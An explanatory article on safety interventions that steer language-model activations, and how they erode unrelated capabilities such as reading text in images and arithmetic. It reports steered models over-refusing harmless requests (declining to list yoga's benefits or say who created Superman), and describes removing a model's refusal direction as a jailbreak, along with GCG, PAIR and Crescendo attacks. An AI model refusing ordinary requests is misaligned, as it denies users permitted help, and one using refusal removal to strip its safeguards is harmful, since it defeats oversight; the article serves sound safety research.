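# Why safety interventions on activations erode perception and other unrelated capabilities

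## What a safety intervention on activations changes

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. To make models safer, researchers look for a pattern in those numbers that is associated with harmful content or with refusing, then weaken or strengthen it. The method needs no retraining and works on both text-only models and vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It can also impair abilities that have nothing to do with harm.

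*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) reports how a steering defence called ASTRA affected LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Park, Seo and colleagues tested the model with and without ASTRA on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions about harmless images. With ASTRA, its score for reading text in the images fell by nearly a third, from 26.9 to 18.5, while its score for recognising what the images show rose slightly, from 41.0 to 42.6. Refusals probably do not explain the loss, because ASTRA barely raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused on a separate test, XSTest (from 4.0% to 5.4%). The exact figures deserve some caution, because each subscore is based on few questions and Park and colleagues were testing ASTRA as a rival to their own method. However, the 13-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern.

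*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports that ASTRA causes "little performance drops on benign inputs", and its total scores support this. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the overall MM-Vet score fell from 32.62 to 30.55, and the score on a second benchmark, MMBench, did not fall. But a two-point drop in a total can include a large loss in one ability, and the paper's table does not break the scores down by ability.

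### Activations, and how images enter them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Each layer reads the activation, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that one running activation, the *residual stream*, travels from the bottom of the stack to the top. If h is the activation of a token as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

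h₁ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h₂ = h₁ + MLP(h₁)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. The next layer starts from h₂. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to the activation, so its output stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. An intervention at layer 14 therefore changes the input of every layer above it.

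An encoder, which is a separate network, turns each image into visual tokens with the same format as text tokens. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the language model's input as a single sequence [Z, X], with visual tokens followed by text. The same layers then process both. The activation at the last word of a question is a list of 4,096 numbers, which together can encode what the user wants, the words on a road sign in the photograph and how dangerous the request looks.

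In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe requests by their activations, using text-only inputs with a caption in place of each picture. In the middle layers it was right about 90% of the time. When they replaced the captions with the pictures, accuracy dropped to about 60%, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe. The change kept the meaning roughly constant but moved the activations along a direction that the researchers had defined from text alone. Steering along that direction therefore changes something that pictures also change.

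### Finding a direction

The usual recipe is *difference of means*. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, average within each set and subtract:

r = (mean of h on harmful requests) − (mean of h on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives v, a unit vector that points from harmless to harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 requests in each set. They computed a candidate vector at every layer for each chat-template token after the user's instruction. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while otherwise changing the output little. In Llama-3 8B, the selected vector came from layer 12 of 32.

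The subtraction puts every average difference between the two sets into r, so if the harmful requests are also longer, or more often about chemistry, r will partly reflect length or topic.

Wang and colleagues computed ASTRA's direction from 16 ordinary photographs, whose pixels they altered until the images provoked harmful answers. They masked visual tokens at random to estimate which 15 in each image contributed most to those answers. They then subtracted the activation with those tokens masked from the activation with them in place, and averaged the differences over the images.

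### Three ways to change an activation

With a direction in hand, the simplest step is to add it:

h' = h + αv

The strength α is the same for every input, harmful or not. The *relative strength* is the length of the change divided by the length of h, here |α|/|h|.

*Projection* removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The product v·h measures how far h extends along v, so the change is large for activations that point along v and zero for those at right angles to it.

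The third method uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions: h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant and most of the f's are zero. Each f is the strength of one feature and each d is its direction. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. To steer, they set feature j to a fixed value c:

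h' = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

Setting a feature to zero switches it off, and setting it to a high value forces it on whatever the input. Some implementations replace the original activation with the SAE's full reconstruction, in which only that feature has been changed. This discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, so the model would lose information even if the feature were left unchanged.

A small example shows how projection can damage a harmless input. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers, that the harmful direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and that later layers read the presence of written text off the first number. A photograph of a street sign gives h = (5, 0). Then

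v·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3

h' = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The activation now has no component along v, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. But the text signal has dropped from 5 to 3.2, a loss of 36%, and the second number has gone from 0 to −2.4. The sign was harmless, but its activation overlapped with v. The relative strength of that overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, which is the cosine between the activation and v, and the share of the text signal lost is the square of that cosine. A different harmless activation, (4, −3), is at right angles to v, so removing the component along v would leave it unchanged. Addition with α = 2 changes both activations, moving the first from (5, 0) to (6.2, 1.6) and the second to (5.2, −1.4).

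ASTRA is similar to projection but conditional. It computes the cosine between v and h − h₀, where h₀ is an average activation over many inputs. If the cosine is positive, ASTRA subtracts α × cosine × |h| along v, so the relative strength is α times the cosine. If the cosine is negative, it does nothing. Wang and colleagues designed this condition to protect harmless inputs, but it protects only those with a negative cosine. A page of text with a positive cosine loses part of its activation, just as an attack would.

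### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusal. Projecting it out at every layer and every token cut Llama-3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it made Gemma 7B decline to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The team also built the projection into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and ran standard tests on the edited models to see what else had changed.

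The average loss was under one percent on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Some losses were larger, up to 6.3 points for Qwen 7B on GSM8K. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues noted that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version gave reasons for a cover-up. The direction also seems to have helped the model answer accurately.

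Subtracting the full vector r at one layer suppressed refusal about as well as projection did, but damaged the model more. In Llama-3 8B, the prediction error on the model's own harmless answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction, but only to 0.213 with projection. This is probably because harmless activations have only a small component along the refusal direction, so projection barely moves them, while subtracting a fixed vector pushes them outside the range the network normally produces.

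Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal. But steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An SAE analysis in the same paper traced this to a core of features that the categories share.

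### Removing harm and pushing towards refusal

Descriptions of safety steering often blur two possible aims. ASTRA removes a direction associated with harmful answers and lets the model answer with what remains, while other methods push the activation towards those that precede a refusal. The two approaches can fail differently. Zhu and colleagues warn that adding a refusal vector also makes a model reject harmless queries. AutoSteer, unlike ASTRA, applies a trained steering matrix when an input aligns closely enough with an unsafe direction. In tests by Park and colleagues, AutoSteer raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 4.0% to 62.4%, but left its text-reading score unchanged at 26.9.

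A chat model refuses most harmful requests, so the harmful and refused prompts are largely the same, and a difference of means cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, which ties the vector more closely to refusal.

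There is good evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation. The distinction matters to anyone approving an intervention, because projecting out a "harmful direction" that is really the refusal direction repeats the 2024 jailbreak and makes the model less safe.

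### The capability tax

The *capability tax* is the fall in performance on tasks that the intervention's designers did not mean to affect. It is measured separately for each task, as the score before steering minus the score after. ASTRA's tax on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 8.4 points for reading text and −1.6 points, a small gain, for recognition. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses the similar term "foundational-capability tax" for losses on MMLU and GSM8K, which were about three and two points respectively in Llama-3.1-8B under strong steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) sets a limit on the loss and looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs to be counted separately, because a model scores nothing on a question it declines, even if it could still answer it correctly.

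If directions in a network were random, a narrow intervention would barely affect unrelated capabilities. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so by the same calculation as in the street sign example, a projection would remove about 0.02% of an unrelated signal. A loss of a third needs another explanation. Directions in a trained network may overlap far more than random ones, in part because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions (*superposition*). The vector may also contain useful information along with the harm. Or the intervention may be stronger than a single projection at one place. For example, Arditi and colleagues projected at every layer, and ASTRA multiplies its change by a tuned α.

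An intervention may also cause damage that nobody checks for. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three language models towards answering harmful requests and then tested their other behaviour. Nearly everything changed, including how readily the models agreed with users. The one exception was performance on GPQA, a test of expert-level reasoning and the kind of benchmark that people run to check for damage.

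Even a well-chosen benchmark can miss the loss if the steering barely acts during the test. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when the intervention acted only on the last token, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when it acted on all tokens. MMLU takes its answer from a single pass through the model, so last-token steering acts only once per question. When the model writes a long answer, the steering acts again at each new token, as it does in ASTRA.

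## How to measure what a steered model has lost

Anyone who steers a model must choose a layer and a strength, often from dozens of combinations, and the choice can bias the measurement that follows. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings on one benchmark and keeps the one that loses the fewest points. Part of its advantage is luck, because it happened to suit those particular questions. On new questions the luck disappears and the loss looks larger. The way round this is to make every choice on one set of data and take the final measurement on another:

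1. Compute the steering vector from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer and strength on a second set, which includes tests of the capabilities to be protected.
3. Freeze the vector, layer and strength.
4. Compare the steered and unsteered models on new questions of the same kinds. If the intervention fails, report the failure and do not retune.
5. Test capabilities that played no part in the choice.

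For each method it compares, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses one steering strength on calibration data and keeps it fixed through all later tests. Deepanshu Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* carries out the procedure in the most detail.

### A loss budget and a confidence bound

Raj steered four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and agreeing with whatever the user thinks. Each model was steered both toward and away from each behaviour, giving 56 combinations. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers to the same questions that did not. For refusal, Raj used 275 pairs of answers to compute the vector, 92 to choose the setting and 91 for the final test.

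To pick a layer, Raj tried all of them at a standard strength, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. Raj chose the layer where the behaviour moved furthest in the two directions combined. This choice did not consider capabilities at this stage, so a neighbouring layer might have given almost the same control while damaging them less.

They did decide the strength. Raj protected three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). For each strength, a bootstrap gave a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. The bootstrap draws a new sample of questions from the old one, with repeats allowed, keeps each question's steered and unsteered results together, recomputes the change, and does this 10,000 times. The rule then uses the pessimistic end of the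 interval:

Lₖ(α) = lower end of the interval for the accuracy change on benchmark k, at strength α

C(α) = the smallest of the three values Lₖ(α)

Strength α is allowed if C(α) ≥ −ε

Here ε is the loss budget, which Raj set at 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Among the strengths the budget allows, the rule picks the one that changes the behaviour most. The *frontier* is the set of these largest changes, one for each budget. Zero is always on the list of strengths, so the rule can leave the model unsteered. It matters that the budget applies to the worst benchmark rather than the average, because the benchmark that set the limit varied. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models.

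A small calculation shows how strict the rule is. Suppose that on 1,500 questions steering breaks 60 right answers and fixes 45 wrong ones. The net loss is 15 questions, or 1 point. With b answers broken and f fixed out of n, the standard error is

√(b + f − (b − f)²/n) / n

which is about 0.68 points here. The lower end of the interval is about −1 − 1.96 × 0.68 = −2.3 points, so this strength passes the 3-point budget and fails the 1-point budget. If steering had broken 50 answers and fixed 50, with no net loss at all, the lower end would still be −1.3, and the 1-point budget would reject it.

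### What survived on new data

After freezing each setting, Raj tested it on held-out questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still clearly moved in the intended direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget under the same confidence-bound rule.

| Loss budget | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Survived on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
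| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects were nearly the same on new data. Across all 109 distinct settings, the probability of the target answer shifted by an average of 12.5 points on the selection data and 12.4 on the new data. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 passed the capability test again.

Two things probably contributed to those failures. First, the rule picks the strongest setting that still passes, so the chosen settings tend to lie close to the limit, and some passed by luck. Second, the confidence bound is strict when the limit is 1 point, as the calculation above suggests, and Raj concedes that low survival there may partly reflect the bound rather than real damage. A failed setting therefore hasn't been shown to lower the score by more than a point. Certifying a 1-point limit will probably take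 far more than 1,500 questions per benchmark, and it would help to choose settings that pass with some margin.

### Losses outside the protected tests

Models steered with the settings chosen under the 3-point budget did worse on tests that the budget did not cover. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on average, and by more at higher relative strengths. Accuracy on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average.

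Raj tested GSM8K on only 64 questions, so each one is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop. If steering broke 14 answers and fixed 7, the score would fall by 10.9 points, but the 95% interval for the change would run from about −25 to +3. The average over all 56 conditions is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than the number of conditions suggests, because they all used the same 64 questions. I think this is decent evidence that arithmetic got worse overall, but poor evidence about which settings caused the drop.

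The length of the answers may matter as much as the subject, since GSM8K needs a written solution and the protected tests do not. When Raj had the models write freely under the same settings, Llama 3.1 also failed to stop on 7 of 24 prompts with refusal steered down, and on 5 of 24 with hallucination steered up. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this fault, so the reserved tests should include some that need long answers.

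Evaluations should also include harder versions of the behaviour nearest to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to reduce over-refusal. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed mostly stable, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with a difference-of-means vector lowered its safety score on those requests only from 97% to 93%. When jailbreak text preceded the requests, steering lowered the score from 55% to 27%.

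A change of language can have a similar effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested steered models in English and four other languages. A difference-of-means vector on Gemma 2 2B had almost the same intended effect in English as in the other languages. But it lowered the score for how well answers addressed the question, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages.

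### Controls

A change in a score after steering does not prove that the direction caused it. Any sufficiently large push might have done the same. Raj compared each frozen setting with 20 vectors of each of these kinds:

| Control | What it shares with the real vector | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Length | Any push of that size would work |
| Vector from shuffled labels | Length, examples and method of calculation | The examples or the method produce the effect, whatever the labels |
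| Random vector matched for output disruption | Amount of change in the output on unrelated prompts | Any equally disruptive push would work |

Raj shuffled the labels by swapping the two answers in each pair with probability one half before averaging. Raj also scaled a random vector to match the real vector's disruption, so that it changed next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as that vector did.

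Matching disruption is necessary because vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the approximation for a small push of length c along a unit vector v:

disruption ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Disruption here is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly the output changes in response to a small push in each direction. If a push in a random direction barely changes the output, a random vector of equal length is too weak a comparison.

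In Raj's experiments, the real vectors shifted behaviour by 12.4 points on average, while each model's control average was between −1.1 and 1.4 points. The real vector shifted behaviour more than at least 97.5% of the random vectors in 105 of the 109 settings, but more than at least 97.5% of the shuffled vectors in only 79.

*SteerCheck* offers a likely reason for the difference. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine between a real steering vector for Qwen3-14B and 320 vectors of each control type. The random vectors were almost at right angles to the real one, with cosines that had a standard deviation of 0.014, but 25.3% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Suppose that every pair's difference is mostly the same vector u plus some noise. Shuffling flips the signs of these differences at random, and the copies of u rarely cancel exactly when summed. The remainder is short, but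 it still points largely along u or against it, and rescaling restores it to full length. Some shuffled vectors are therefore close copies of the real one, and anyone using this control should report the cosines.

Raj scored the controls on the target behaviour only. Explaining a loss of capability requires running the same vectors on the capability tests too. If random vectors matched for disruption lower the GSM8K score as much as the real steering vector does, the loss comes from general disturbance. If only the real vector lowers the score, something about its direction is responsible.

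### Refusals, malformed answers and wrong answers

Most benchmarks give no point for a wrong answer, a refusal, or an answer the scoring program cannot parse. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions for vision-language models, counts refusals and unparseable answers as incorrect so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. This is sensible for ranking models, but it hides why a steered model's score fell.

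Take a model that answers 140 of 200 harmless questions correctly, and two interventions that each lower its score by 10 points:

| | Unsteered | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | 60 | 52 | 80 |
| Refused | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Score | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Score after requiring an answer to every question | 70% | 70% | 60% |

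Under A, the model can still answer as well as before, but it declines 28 questions, 20 of which it gets right when pressed to answer. Under B, the model has become worse at the task. A calls for a better way of deciding when to steer, while B calls for a different vector, layer or strength.

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt is known to risk losses like A's. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a steered model that declines to say who created Superman. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss like B's. Forcing a refusal feature on in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its MMLU score from 68.8% to as low as 36.0%. The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers. However, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, so some of the loss may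 be a bias towards one letter. Reordering the options would help to separate that bias from lost knowledge.

Refusals can also raise a score. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that steered Llama 2 7B towards truthful answers. The model's truthfulness score rose, but refusals also rose to 31% of all answers, and the judge counted "I have no comment" as true.

Formatting errors are easy to mistake for missing knowledge. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) marked any reply without a valid answer tag wrong, and noted that missing tags usually went with incoherent text. Those replies probably do reflect damage, but a missing tag in an otherwise sound answer would not. Poor formatting can also hide a loss. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, mainly because it did not follow the formatting instructions. Steering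 could not lower that score, so the test could not reveal a loss until they graded the answers more leniently.

Sorting the lost points takes three steps. The first is to label every reply from both models as correct, wrong, malformed or refused. The second is to regrade the malformed replies by hand or with a more lenient program. The third is to ask the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) re-asks refused questions in this way to estimate underlying accuracy. On questions that a model answered under two different prompts, the results agreed more than 90% of the time, which suggests that changing the prompt has little effect on the results. Accuracy on answered questions alone is a weaker check, because a model that refuses mainly hard questions will look better than it is.

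Refusal labels also need checking, because programs that detect refusals by their opening words make mistakes. *EmoRSS* (2026) notes that its own measure counts a reply as a refusal even if it apologises and then answers the question. Scoring by the most probable answer letter, as *EmoRSS* does for MMLU, removes refusals from the result. This isolates what the model knows, but that knowledge doesn't help a user who receives a refusal.

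The evidence that refusals don't cause ASTRA's loss in text reading comes from XSTest, whose prompts differ from those in MM-Vet. Counting the refused, malformed and misread answers on MM-Vet itself would show whether refusals cause the loss.

### Averages and small subtests

An average over subtests can hide a large loss on one of them. If one of eight equally weighted subtests falls by 24 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 3, and gains on other subtests can offset even that. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect, and that the ranking of methods changed from one measure to another. An average over interventions can also hide large losses. Sprejer and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 14 styles, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.1% to an average of 46.3%. Accuracy was 60.8% when the model was steered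 to be concise, but 24.7% when it was steered to be educational.

Over-refusal is particularly easy to miss because it tends to affect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU has few of those. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) started from harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, they wrote ten harmless ones, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words, and measured how many the steered model still answered. Some steering methods made models refuse many of these harmless prompts while MMLU scores barely changed.

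A change in a benchmark score combines gains and losses. After the *EmoRSS* intervention, which aims to reduce refusals of emotionally worded requests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 65.0% to 61.5%: 85 answers went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. If steering had no overall effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 3 times in 1,000, so the loss is probably real.

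The same 3.5-point fall on a small subtest would be weak evidence of a real loss. If steering changes 13.5% of answers, as it did there, the margin of error is about 9 points on 64 questions, 7 points on 100 and 2 points on 1,500. Reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 600 questions, and reaching 1 point takes more than 5,000. Splitting a benchmark into many subtests also produces false alarms. With 20 subtests and 95% intervals, about one will appear to change even if nothing has. It is best to choose the abilities that matter before looking at the results, test each with enough questions, and retest any unexpected loss on new questions.

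## What refusal steering costs language models

In experiments, refusal steering has lowered benchmark scores by anywhere from two or three points to almost the entire score. O'Brien and colleagues found the largest drops when they forced refusal features to activate in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Forcing a refusal feature on

The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. To find refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and identified the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They set each of these to 12 in turn and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, which contains safe and unsafe requests, including some disguised as role-play or hypotheticals. One feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts more than any other. The team tested that feature at 10, which they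 considered the best balance, and at 12, for maximum refusal.

| Phi-3 Mini (all figures in %) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt urging caution | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

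Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 points. But accuracy fell by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K, and the model refused two thirds of safe prompts. The benchmark answers contained no refusals, so the lost accuracy is a separate problem from the over-refusal. Accuracy fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, including those unrelated to harm. In world history, it fell from 81% to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

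A much weaker setting was enough against GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Setting two refusal features to 4 cut GCG's success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU scores fell 3 points and GSM8K scores did not fall. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, was harder to stop. Setting the main feature to 4 cut PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, and reducing it to 10% required the damaging setting of 12.

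The results for longer conversations are less reliable. In Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns, the average success rate fell from 56% to 33% with the feature set to 12. But with the system prompt alone, the success rate was 29% in one set of runs and 71% in another. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of using a language model as judge.

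Refusal may not be the cause of the lost accuracy, since strongly steering a feature with no obvious link to safety can do similar damage. When the researchers forced on a feature linked to Western philosophy, some benchmark scores fell even further than they had with the refusal feature. The steered model also brought up philosophy in unrelated answers and credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

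### What the SAE itself costs

O'Brien and colleagues isolated the effect of the SAE's imperfect reconstruction by passing Phi-3 Mini's activations through the SAE without changing any features. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, but TruthfulQA rose by about 1 point and GSM8K by 3. Reconstruction therefore accounts for at most 2.3 of the 32.8 points that MMLU lost when the refusal feature was set to 12, and for none of the loss on GSM8K.

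Reconstruction error may account for even less of the loss, because in the main experiments the researchers added it back. Steering then changed only the chosen feature: h' = h + (c − f)d. Nearly all of the loss would therefore come from moving the activation along the feature's direction d.

The 3-point gain on GSM8K may only reflect differences between test runs. In another experiment, the team steered only prompts that a classifier had labelled unsafe, and the model scored 84.7% on GSM8K. A classifier should rarely flag school arithmetic, so this was effectively the unsteered model. If its true score is nearer 85% than 82.5%, steering harmed performance slightly more than the table suggests.

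### Equal refusals, unequal losses

The team found two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B, 22992 and 28305, called A and B here. At suitable settings, both raised refusals of unsafe prompts to exactly the same level.

| Llama 3.1 8B (all figures in %) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
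| Feature A set to 2.5 | 76.5 | 7.9 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| Feature B set to 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 76.6 |
| Feature A set to 3.0 | 81.0 | 12.7 | 57.6 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| Feature B set to 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

At 76.5% refusal, feature A cost 40 points on GSM8K and feature B cost 2. The reason is probably that refusal and arithmetic depend on different parts of the push. Let r be the direction in which a small change to the activation raises refusal fastest, and a the direction in which it improves arithmetic fastest. For a small push of length c along d,

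change in refusal ≈ c(d·r)

change in arithmetic ≈ c(d·a)

As a hypothetical example, suppose that d·r is 0.4 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B. A push of 2.5 on A or 2.0 on B then raises refusal by 1. If d·a is −0.3 for A and −0.05 for B, the same pushes lower arithmetic by 0.75 for A and 0.1 for B. Two features can therefore raise refusal equally but reduce arithmetic by different amounts.

Feature A also needed a longer push, and disruption grows faster than the length of the push. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports steering a model with 1.5 billion parameters to rely more on the text in its prompt. Each doubling of the steering strength roughly quadrupled the KL divergence of the model's predictions, from 0.019 to 0.076 to 0.303. This fits the rule in *SteerCheck* that, for small pushes, disruption grows with the square of the length. By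 that rule, a push of 2.5 disrupts the output about 1.6 times as much as a push of 2.0 in an equally sensitive direction.

Feature B's advantage on arithmetic disappeared at higher steering strength. At a strength of 3.0, GSM8K accuracy was about 7% with either feature, although B still did far better on TruthfulQA. It therefore makes sense to compare candidate features at the same refusal rate, chosen to match what the deployment needs.

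Choosing a steering feature only by how often it produces refusals can make a model refuse safe prompts and do worse on unrelated tasks. In the initial search, the feature chosen for Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 65% of safe ones. With the runner-up, it refused 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones. In the full tests at a steering strength of 12, the model's GSM8K accuracy was 35.6% with the chosen feature and 76.9% with the runner-up.

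### Changes in other behaviour

Benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic cover only part of what steering can change. Siu and colleagues ran five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 17 datasets. They steered towards answering harmful requests, towards fewer hallucinations and towards less social bias, then measured how far everything else had moved:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

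The average covers all datasets outside the target behaviour. Squaring makes gains and losses count equally, so the average measures change rather than damage.

Steering most changed moral or political judgement and social behaviour, which includes flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The highest entanglement for any group of behaviours was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. Some side effects had no consistent direction. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

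The stable reasoning scores are limited evidence that steering preserves reasoning. Siu and colleagues limited answers to 64 tokens and asked for an immediate reply, so they did not test worked solutions. Models of this size also tend to score only slightly above guessing on GPQA, so their scores have little room to fall. The standard procedure also rejected any vector that changed predictions on harmless instructions too much (a KL divergence above 0.1). Without that filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled.

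*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes such side effects to shared subspaces, small sets of directions that several behaviours use.

Fine-tuning may increase this overlap. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared pretrained and fine-tuned models that were steered to suppress social stereotypes. The steering worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

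Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes activations more *anisotropic*, meaning concentrated in a narrower range of directions. This concentration raises the cosines between unrelated signals. In the street sign example, projection removed a share of the signal equal to the squared cosine, so raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the loss from 1% to 25%. The hypothesis matters for safety steering, which people mostly apply to fine-tuned chat models.

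### Studies that found small losses

Joschka Braun and colleagues warned in a 2024 post, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, that many steering papers either did not measure lost performance or used methods that understated it. More recent papers usually report some benchmark scores, and several found little damage.

Goyal and Daumé tested five methods of reducing over-refusal on four models, with 500 questions per test. Only one of the 20 combinations of method and model caused a statistically significant loss of general ability. In that one, they trained the vector directly to make Qwen2.5 7B produce the desired answers, and MMLU fell from 62% to 33% and GSM8K from 19% to 2%. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points.

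The other 19 results do not show that steering has little effect on capabilities, because the significance test can miss moderate losses. The difference-of-means vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 7 points, and the directly trained vectors lowered both Llama models' scores by 8 points, but the researchers reported none of these drops as significant.

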